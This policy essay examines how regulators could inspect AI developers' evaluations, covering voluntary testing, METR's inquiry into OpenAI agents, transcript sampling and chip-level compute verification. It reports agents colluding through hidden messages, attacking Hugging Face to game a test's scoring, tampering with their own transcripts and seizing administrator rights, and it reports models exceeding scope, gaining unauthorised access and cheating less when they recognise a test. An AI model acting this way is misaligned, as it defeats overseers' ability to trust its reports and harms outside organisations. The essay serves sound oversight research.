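The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, were to give the centre access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models with developers' cooperation and has no legal power to demand access.

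The US and British institutes can test what a model can do, so they need not rely on the developer's own scores. But testing a model is different from inspecting the company, because a tester with access to a finished model can't tell whether the developer ran an earlier test, got a worrying result and left it out of its report. The developer also knows when the test will happen, because it has to provide the model.

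A developer that stopped cooperating would break no law, though it might damage its relations with the government. In 2026 the White House also drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing leading models before wider release. It shared an outline with a few technology companies but had not published the details by September, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. More than two dozen AI safety advocates have called on it to publish them. Without the details, outsiders can't judge what a successful review means.

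### METR's investigation of OpenAI

The best-documented outside inquiry into an AI incident followed an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve breaking into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported these findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

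METR had called for independent investigations of such incidents, and on 29 July it reached an agreement with OpenAI for the inquiry. No regulator ordered it. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of an OpenAI model to analyse the records.

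OpenAI gave the researchers:

- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long
- a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers

This is a lot of access for a voluntary inquiry, and it improved during the work. At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. That search could have missed agents that behaved differently. After the investigators raised this problem, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

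METR then checked for gaps by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so it had a record of just over 90% of the activity itself. This was a clever way to check whether the transcripts were complete, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

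OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators could not examine how training had led to the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would prevent another attack. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope. METR had wanted independent investigators to look into the causes and the fixes, and acknowledged that a full inquiry could take months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

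The investigators also could not question or test the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents made mistakes, and METR could not be sure that the model they ran on, one of the two involved in the attack, was honest.

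Some of the records may have been unreliable even if everyone at OpenAI was honest. The agents had tried to tamper with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked commands, though the fakes it found were small and obvious. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI made the copy that METR used, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board significantly but could not rule it out. To guard against such tampering, inspectors need a copy of the records that is made as the test runs and that the agents can't reach.

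OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers cannot check this, though METR had good reason to protect its reputation.

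METR also acknowledged a more basic weakness of voluntary inquiries. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though METR stands by its conclusions. FDA inspectors do not face this pressure because they do not need a hospital's invitation to return.

### The arrangements compared

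| Arrangement | Who inspects | What they may see | Notice to the developer | What triggers it | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission or experts it appoints | Documents, the model, its code and weights, and the computers hosting it | Written request with a deadline, no fixed minimum | Doubts about compliance, or a systemic risk | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
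| California's SB 53 (in force) | Nobody; the state receives reports | Published frameworks and model reports, incident reports | No inspection | New models, incidents and regular reporting dates | Penalties for failing to publish or report |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody; the state receives reports | Much the same as in California | No inspection | Much the same as in California | Penalties for failing to publish or report |
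| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | An auditor the developer hires | Records, staff and systems needed for the audit | No set period | Once a year | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (proposed) | A licensed organisation the developer hires | Unredacted records, staff and systems | No set period; "timely access upon request" | A report at least every six months, or an order from Commerce | Up to $1 million a day, and possibly a court order |
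| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | The developer's practices and its models | Unclear | Periodic assessments | Unclear |
| US and British institutes (voluntary) | Government testers | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | By agreement | Usually a new model | No legal penalty |
| METR and OpenAI (voluntary) | Three outside researchers | Transcripts, the message board, interviews with staff | By agreement, 16 days after the attack ended | The Hugging Face attack | No legal penalty |

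None of these arrangements clearly provides for an unannounced visit to a developer of AI models.

### The case for stronger powers

The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for a right to inspect AI developers. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to high. METR's inquiry went as far as it did because OpenAI kept agreeing to provide more. Another company could refuse, or agree only when it expected to look good. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes. If companies would not agree to this, the commenter wanted the law to require it.

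A right to see records is of little use if the developer never made them. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late unless records are made at the time and verification is truly independent. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but a verifier who arrives six months after a test would still depend on what the developer chose to record during the test.

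Supporters of private verification argue that it can keep up with the technology. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King favours licensing verifiers because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. But someone would still have to check the verifiers, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would license them.

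### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have good reasons to worry about who sees their records. Transcripts and training details can reveal methods that competitors would like to copy, and OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the excerpts in METR's report. Model weights are a bigger concern, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and every outside inspector with a copy is another possible target for theft.

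Most inspections could avoid that risk by keeping the sensitive material where it is. METR's researchers worked at OpenAI's offices, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to work at theirs. The EU regulation requires appointed experts to keep information confidential and maintain security measures throughout their appointment.

The restrictions can also get in the way of an inspection. An auditor who can't copy a document may struggle to prove later what it contained, whereas the FDA has a legal right to copy a trial site's records. The FRONTIER Act deals with this better for very large developers, whose security rules for verifiers would have to be "narrowly tailored". Verifiers would also have to report any significant limit on their access. A compromise would be to keep copies of important records on the developer's premises, sealed so that neither side could change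 them.

The need to protect a developer's secrets is a better reason to control what inspectors take away than to give long notice. A developer could vet a small group of inspectors in advance without knowing which day they would come or which test they would ask about.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. The free computing METR used was worth 0.004% of the $10 billion in AI spending that helps define a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act. That figure excludes the time of OpenAI's staff, who had to collect data and answer questions while still investigating the attack themselves. Continuing verification would also cost much more than six days of work by three people.

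For smaller developers, the same work could be a serious burden. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends the spending thresholds in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* as a way to spare them unnecessary red tape. But if training became cheaper, a company that spends less than $1 billion over three years could build a dangerous model without meeting the thresholds. The bill would let Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them.

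## What would an inspection of AI evaluations examine, and what would notice change?

An inspector of AI evaluations would compare a developer's published test results with the settings, logs and transcripts behind them, much as an FDA inspector compares a marketing application with patient charts. Advance notice should do little harm when the evidence is an automatic log that the developer can't alter. Notice probably matters more for interviews, working habits and tests that nobody logged. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of notice on AI developers, so these conclusions about notice are extrapolated from hospitals, restaurants and factories.

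### From a test to a published score

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a long report released with a new model. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. The two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, so it acted as both sponsor and trial site.

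One of the tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, consists of 66 technical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Somebody made a series of choices to produce these scores, and each choice should have left a record.

The developer first chooses which snapshot of the model to evaluate. Snapshots are copies saved during training, and they can behave differently. In its summary of the risk evaluations, Anthropic writes that it ran all of them on the final snapshot of Mythos. Two pages later, it explains that several scores for biological and chemical risks came from an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Anthropic may have meant the first statement more narrowly. An inspector could check which snapshot was used by comparing the identifier in each run's log with that of the released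 model.

The model can also change during a test. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, flagged a task, an older model could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Evaluators who read only the answers could not tell which model they had tested.

The next choices are the prompt, the tools and how much reasoning the model may do, which Anthropic calls "effort". For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic used its own coding tool and maximum effort. An inspector would check this against the configuration file and the full text of the prompt.

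On FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort because it made more unrequested changes at higher settings. Anthropic disclosed this. It also disclosed that adding an instruction to be brief reduced these changes, and that the published scores came from runs without it. Another developer could publish only its highest score and not disclose its other attempts. If it tested five equally good settings, and each score had a standard error of 2 percentage points, the highest score would on average be about 2.3 points too high.

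The number of attempts is easier to check. Anthropic ran each Terminal-Bench task 10 times with Mythos, for 660 attempts in all, and 15 times with Fable. If each attempt either passes or fails, a score of 60.9% means that 402 of the 660 attempts passed. A short program could count the passes in the logs and show whether someone had, for example, run each task 12 times and dropped two of the attempts.

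Scoring can require more judgement. For a set of 71 physics problems, experts corrected the wording of 31, and Anthropic then had one of its older models mark the answers. An inspector could compare the old and new wording, and ask a physicist to mark a random selection of answers without seeing the model's marks. The selection should include answers marked correct, because a developer that looks for marking errors only among the failures will only find reasons to raise the score. On another programming test, Anthropic read the failed attempts and found that the automatic tests had wrongly rejected some valid solutions.

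Developers may also exclude tasks or attempts, for example because the computer crashed. Another company, Proximal, ran Fable 5.1 on a set of 34 long engineering tasks. Anthropic reports that the model led on 22 of the 33 tasks for which every model produced a scored result, so the comparison left out one task. An inspector would want a list of every attempt, the reason for each exclusion, and when that reason was recorded, even if the exclusion looks harmless, as this one does. A reason recorded after the score was known deserves more suspicion.

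Finally, the developer summarises the results and can make mistakes in doing so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview originally attributed a quotation from another model to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally gave the wrong effort setting for the model's best result on one test. Anthropic corrected both within two days. These were small mistakes, but an outsider couldn't have found them without the transcript or the settings.

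### Running the test again

Unlike an FDA inspector, who can't repeat a drug trial, an inspector of AI evaluations can often repeat the test. Outsiders have already done something similar for Terminal-Bench. On the public leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 scores 51.8%, compared with 52.3% in Anthropic's own tests, and Fable 5 scores 44.5%, compared with 42.0%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

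Repeating a test is a good way to check for an invented score, which comparing records may miss if somebody falsified the original log. But, like government testing of finished models, it can't reveal a worrying result that the developer left out of the card. It also requires the developer to keep the exact snapshot and software used in the test.

Outside reviewers have had very different amounts of access to the underlying records. For a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR (2025) received unredacted sample data from the assessments behind an earlier system card, and asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the main assumptions. A year later, METR staff reviewing another Anthropic report relied solely on the company's internal version of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).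 Anthropic could veto publication of the review but did not redact anything. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and expected better access in future.

Reading a report closely can expose weak arguments and contradictions, but it is a poor way to find out whether the numbers are right.

### The effect of notice on each kind of record

In Las Vegas restaurants, a short warning mainly reduced the faults that a manager could correct quickly. If the same is true of AI developers, the effect of notice will depend on how easily staff can change or hide each kind of evidence.

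| Evidence | What a developer could do after a warning | Probable effect of notice |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs with fixed timestamps, copied to storage outside its control | Prepare explanations for awkward entries | Small |
| Logs that its own staff can edit | Delete or rewrite entries | Small if edits leave a trace, otherwise large |
| Prompts, settings and scoring code | Change them to match the report | Small if the full history of changes survives |
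| Reasons for excluding attempts | Write them afterwards | Large if they have no reliable date |
| Runs outside the logging system | Delete the files | Large |
| Informal decisions, such as a conversation about which result to publish | Agree on a common account | Large |
| Interviews | Rehearse the answers | Large |
| Everyday working practice | Follow the rules during the visit | Large |

The first row depends on who controls the storage, because a timestamp is reliable only if the people and AI agents who can edit it are. If a copy of the log is kept in separate storage, a developer with weeks of notice would have little opportunity to change the log, though the developer might still find an innocent-sounding explanation for a failed test.

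Altering records is probably faster at an AI developer than at a clinic. A developer could have its own models rewrite thousands of transcripts overnight. The rewritten transcripts might not match the backups, the access logs or the results of a repeated test, but an inspector would have to check all of these to notice.

Unlogged runs are harder for inspectors to find. Suppose a researcher tries a dangerous request on a new model from a laptop, gets a detailed answer and doesn't save it in the official log. Inspectors who arrive without warning and ask to see recent work might find a file containing the answer or a message to a colleague about it. After two weeks' notice, both could be gone, and the official log would contain no record of either.

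Interviews lose spontaneity when staff have time to prepare, but notice can also make them more useful. For example, an engineer who ran a test six months ago may need to look up why the team excluded some attempts. Inspectors could get both benefits by interviewing people without warning and letting them send corrections later.

These effects may be smaller than the table suggests. The Danish hospital trial found no significant difference between announced and unannounced visits. But those hospitals had little to lose, and an AI developer whose test results determine whether it can release a model would have a stronger reason to prepare.

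The practical case against unannounced inspections is weaker at an AI developer than at a hospital. Interrupting an engineer's work doesn't disrupt patient care, and most of the evidence is electronic, so it doesn't matter much if one person is away.

A regulator that has to give notice can still limit what the developer can change before the visit. It can request a copy of the full list of runs in the same message that announces the visit, order the developer to preserve all records from that moment, and choose the transcripts only on arrival, as FDA inspectors can do with charts. These steps don't help with files that someone deleted before the notice or that never appeared on the list.

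An unannounced visit to the developer wouldn't stop the model itself from recognising a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models could tell test conversations from real ones well above chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But in a small, tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), one model cheated in 34% of attempts normally and in 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark.

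### How many transcripts to read

A transcript records what a model received, did and answered in one run of a test. Suppose a developer's staff mishandled 0.5% of transcripts, for example by marking a dangerous answer as harmless. If an inspector draws n transcripts at random from a very long list, each has a 99.5% chance of having been handled properly, so the chance that none was mishandled is 0.995^n. This falls below 5% at n = 598, so about 600 transcripts give a 95% chance of including at least one that was mishandled.

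The number of runs an inspector must read depends heavily on how often the fault occurs. In 9 of 43 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An inspector who knew nothing about the incident would have had to read only 11 of the 43 runs, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the nine.

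Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers much rarer incidents. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. If each case filled one transcript, an inspector choosing transcripts at random would have to read more than half of them to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

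| Fault | Random transcripts needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 9 of 43 runs | 11 |
| 3 of 660 runs | 417 |
| 0.5% of a very long list | 598 |
| 4 of 481 million transcripts | about 254 million |

The second row uses the number of Terminal-Bench attempts for Mythos. Mishandling three of them would change the score by less than half a percentage point, well within the test's random error, so reading 417 transcripts to find them would be a waste of time. But in a safety test, a single transcript can be important if it shows a model breaking into a real company.

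If all 600 transcripts are in order, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.5% of the list is faulty. On a list of 481 million, that could still be up to about 2.4 million transcripts.

### A complete list and a competent reviewer

The calculation assumes that the inspector draws from a complete list of runs. Auditors call this list the sampling frame, and a transcript that isn't on it can't be selected. If half of the mishandled transcripts are missing from the list, the chance of including one in a sample of 600 falls from 95% to about 78%. If all of them are missing, the inspector won't find one even by reading every transcript on the list.

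Lists can be incomplete even when a developer is sincerely looking for problems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. In August 2026, while collecting files for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but had been left out of the search. These contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts only after this discovery, which is a small point in favour of outside inquiries because the company made it while preparing for one.

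The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half of the faulty transcripts, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 600 again falls to about 78%, and they would need to read about 1,200 to get back to 95%.

A 50% detection rate may be optimistic for subtle faults. peralice at first thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's account of its solution sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the code differed from those in the account. A reviewer who read only the final answer would have marked these attempts as false alarms. In another review, METR (2026) noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment of a model had missed, and suspected there might be more.

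An inspector can measure the reviewers' detection rate by adding transcripts with known faults to the ones they review, without telling them which ones. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, their detection rate is about 70%. That estimate applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

Reading 600 long transcripts would also take one person 15 weeks, at an hour each. AI reviewers are much faster, and Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan had flagged. But a model may have the same blind spots as the one it is checking, so an inspector should use models from more than one developer and have people reread a random sample of the transcripts those models cleared.

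Random sampling works best alongside a targeted search. Inspectors could read every excluded attempt, every case in which two graders disagreed, and anything a staff member had complained about, then draw a few hundred of the remaining transcripts at random. The random sample would help them estimate what the search had missed.

### Registering evaluations in advance

Inspectors could get a more complete list of evaluations if developers had to register each one before running it. Each entry would state the model to be tested, the tasks, prompts and tools, the planned number of attempts, the scoring method, and the grounds for excluding an attempt. The system would give every run an identifier linked to its entry. At the inspection, each registered evaluation should have either a published result or an explanation of why there is none.

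*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for clearer reporting of AI tests, similarly covers whether the people who built a test publicly registered their plan beforehand, with a reliable timestamp. The plan would include the test's scope, methods and criteria for leaving out tasks. Because this registers only the test's design, developers would also have to register each use of the test to supply a list of runs.

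Registration would make some ordinary choices easier to judge. In the FrontierCode example, an inspector could see whether the developer had planned to publish the result at medium effort or picked it after seeing all five results. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported the result of a test of whether models can design DNA that escapes safety screening, but said it intends to drop the test because it doubts that the scores are a good measure of real danger. If a developer dropped a test without such an explanation, an inspector could use the register to see that the test was missing.

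A public register could reveal the content of tests, and some tests lose their value if their content leaks into a model's training data. The developer could instead deposit the plan with a regulator or an independent body and publish only a title and date. Registration should also allow unplanned tests, because researchers often find new dangers through them and forbidding them would make models less safe. Researchers could register such work as exploratory and log the runs, without promising a particular analysis.

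A developer could try to hide a test by not registering it. But the test would still use computing power, so an inspector might find it by comparing the register with the compute log, which records which chips ran which jobs. The developer would also need everyone involved to keep quiet, and an employee could report an unregistered test more easily than a result that the developer chose, for debatable reasons, not to publish.

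### Visiting every developer

There are so few leading AI developers that a regulator could visit all of them every year, but inspectors' time to check individual tests would be scarce.

The capabilities chapter of the Fable 5.1 card covers more than 30 tests. If each test took two inspectors a week to check, 30 tests would take 60 person-weeks. Anthropic released at least six models between 9 June and 9 November 2026, going by its 2026 system cards and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that rate, with as many tests for every model, checking Anthropic's capabilities chapters alone would take about 19 full-time inspectors, more than half the number of people in the European Commission's evaluation unit in August.

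Some of this work is easy to automate. A program can check in minutes whether the number of passes matches the published score, so inspectors could run that check on every test and keep their time for questions that need judgement. Even then, it would be hard to find enough inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists increasing the number of auditors quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges.

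Inspectors should probably concentrate on the tests that affect decisions about safeguards. An obvious candidate is Anthropic's conclusion in the Fable 5.1 card that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. This conclusion rests partly on ratings by outside specialists, who mostly used an earlier snapshot of the model. Of the three chemists, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and one gave it zero. An inspector would want the original rating sheets, the transcripts of the chemists' sessions, and an explanation of how Anthropic chose the specialists and weighed their views.

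Programming scores matter less for safety, but inspectors should still check a few at random. If they never did, a developer would learn which parts of the card it could embellish without being caught.

### How far the comparison with the FDA holds

Researchers have compared drug and AI oversight for several years, mostly to ask whether a regulator should approve AI models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined in *Safe before sale* (2023) how the FDA's methods could apply to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products depend. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, explains in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that one attraction of approval before sale is that the manufacturer has to prove its product is safe. Without such approval, the authorities often act only after harm has occurred.

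AI Now Institute (2024) also thinks people often use the phrase "FDA for AI" too loosely. The FDA's approach fits best where an AI product has a specific use, because a regulator can then test whether it is safe and effective for that use. For foundation models, the difficulties of applying this approach may be intractable. A drug company names the disease that its drug should treat, whereas people use the same AI model to write poems, diagnose illnesses and look for security flaws.

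This is a strong objection to copying the whole approval process, but a weaker one to inspecting records. An inspector doesn't need to decide whether a general-purpose model is safe for every use to check that a developer ran 660 attempts and reported them all.

The lack of agreed test standards is a bigger problem for inspectors. FDA inspectors can judge a site against the trial's protocol, but AI developers can mostly choose their own tests and change them between models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, says that no standard for documenting dangerous-capability tests is in wide use and that developers' reports vary a lot in detail. Without a protocol or a standard, an inspector can show that a result is false but would struggle to show that the developer ran the test badly.

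A small change to a test can reverse the ranking of two models. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic updated the software for a virology test. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 with the new version, whereas Opus 5 had led by 0.59 to 0.56 with the old one. Anthropic disclosed both sets of scores and doesn't consider the differences meaningful. A less open developer could have published only the set it preferred, and those scores would still have matched the logs.

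Honest records also can't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. It mentions a model that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after the model's release. Inspecting the developer's records wouldn't have revealed the flaw, because nobody had tested for it.

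AI models change much faster than drugs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, and the newer model did as well or better on many tests. If a regulator had given Anthropic 12 weeks' notice on the day it released Fable 5.1, the inspectors would have arrived two weeks after Fable 5.2 was released. Brundage and colleagues warn that some of an audit's conclusions may be out of date within days or weeks. They suggest that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, review major changes as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

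Old records still have some value. If an inspector finds that a developer left bad results out of its last system card, readers have a good reason to distrust the next one, even if it covers a new model. The arrangements for who may edit the logs and who decides which results to publish are also likely to outlast a single model.

A harder problem is that the developer usually produces the data, stores it and writes the report. In a drug trial, the charts stay at the hospital, so hiding a bad result may require people in two organisations to cooperate. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, according to how much the auditor relies on what the company says. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out major deception by the company. Until that changes, any clean inspection result will rest partly on trust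 in the developer.

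## How can compute logs be sampled and checked?

An inspector can compare a developer's compute logs with the chips themselves and with records that other companies hold, such as cloud bills. This reduces the need to trust the developer's own account. If an undeclared run used 1% of a developer's chips, a random sample of about 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one used in that run. But the inspector would need a full list of the chips, and each chip would have to keep a reliable record of its work. Researchers have tested parts of such a system, but nobody appears to have run a complete one at a large developer.

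### What the logs can show

A compute log helps an inspector confirm the size of a training run, which matters because the California and New York laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The inspector can also use it to find training runs or model versions that the developer never declared.

Inspectors can also use the log to check reported tests. If a developer reports 660 attempts at a test, the log should contain a job of about the right length on the right date, run on the model snapshot the developer named. The log doesn't contain the model's answers, so the inspector still needs the transcripts to check the score.

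### Estimating training compute

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a formula that cloud providers could use to calculate how much computing a customer has done:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that maximum it achieves in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

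Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and utilisation is 40%. The total is:

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

This run is just over the legal threshold. At 35% utilisation, the same number of chips running over the same dates would come to 9.1 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. An inspector therefore has to check the utilisation as well.

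Peak speed also depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists published peaks for the A100, an older Nvidia chip, from 19.5 trillion to 624 trillion operations per second. An inspector therefore can't settle a close case with a log that records only chips and hours.

### Shavit's proposal

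The idea of sampling chips to check AI training comes largely from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. The proposal would let governments check that nobody has trained a large model in breach of agreed rules. It relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Anyone who has a file can recalculate its hash, and any change to the file produces a different hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash.

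The scheme works as follows:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards and keep a directory of their owners.
2. At random times, each chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model's weights in its memory, and records a hash of it.
3. The developer keeps a training record with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
4. An inspector draws chips at random from the directory, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
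5. For each hash, the developer supplies the snapshot and the training record that explains it.
6. The inspector repeats short segments of the training to see whether they lead to the weights in the record.

A snapshot contains millions of numbers or more, and they depend on everything that happened earlier in the training, so it should be very hard to invent a different history that ends in the same numbers. The chip saves snapshots at random times because a developer that knew the timing could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

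Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector repeats only the steps between some pairs of saved copies. The hardware introduces small differences, so the inspector has to accept a close match instead of an exact one, which weakens the check. Researchers have found ways to fool earlier methods of this kind, and Shavit left the design of a provably secure one to future work.

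Shavit also calculated how many chips to inspect. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and uses about 4,000 of them for a year to train a model beyond the permitted limit. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that has worked on the training run for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one. Each inspection of a randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and 60 inspections over the year give a 90% chance of catching the run.

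Much smaller runs are harder to find. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would occupy only about ten H100s for a year. Inspectors would need to make about 24,000 inspections a year to catch it among 100,000 chips. The scheme also guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation.

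### How many chips to draw

The calculation is simpler if every chip in the undeclared run keeps a trace that the inspector can read. It then works as it did for transcripts. If the run used 1% of the chips, 299 random draws are enough for a 95% chance of including one of them, and the size of the fleet hardly matters:

| Chips in the fleet | Chips in the undeclared run | Random chips needed for a 95% chance of including one |
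|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 |

However, 1% of a large fleet can do far more computing than 1% of a small one. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and 10,000 perform ten times as many. To catch any run above a fixed size, the inspector has to increase the sample roughly in proportion to the fleet, as in Shavit's calculations.

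Sampling chips is a poor way to find undeclared tests, which can be tiny compared with a training run. If a developer with 100,000 chips used eight of them for a dangerous-capability test, 300 random draws would have a 2.4% chance of including at least one of the eight.

### A full inventory

As with trial sites and transcripts, inspectors can sample only what is on their list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out work in secret data centres.

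Chips are easier to count than trial sites because so few factories can make them. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories in the world were advanced enough in 2023. But chip makers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips for training AI by then, and governments may not be able to locate them all.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of chip owners to help enforce American export controls, and a way to check it without inspectors having to travel. The US government would pick chips at random, and their owners would have to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the right country when the government asked for it. Data centres already replace some chips because they fail (about 0.45% a year in one study), so sending in a few more for checks should cause little disruption.

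A serial number on a label is weak evidence that a server is genuine. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, to deceive inspectors. If that is true, even an in-person visit can fail when the inspector doesn't check that the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that check, and suggest that a cryptographic key built into the chip could also be used to prove its identity.

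### A trace on each chip

Shavit's snapshots suit training runs that last for weeks. With one snapshot every ten days, a chip that worked on a job for a single day would have only about a 10% chance of recording it. If only half the chips in an undeclared run kept a trace, the inspector would have to sample about 600 chips instead of 300. More frequent snapshots would help, but they slow down training because the other chips may have to wait while one saves its memory.

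The developer also uses its chips for other purposes. The same chips can run climate models, for example, and Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish such work from AI training on the chip itself. Until this is solved, some chips would have to be exempt, and a clean inspection would not show how they had been used.

### Fixing the log in advance

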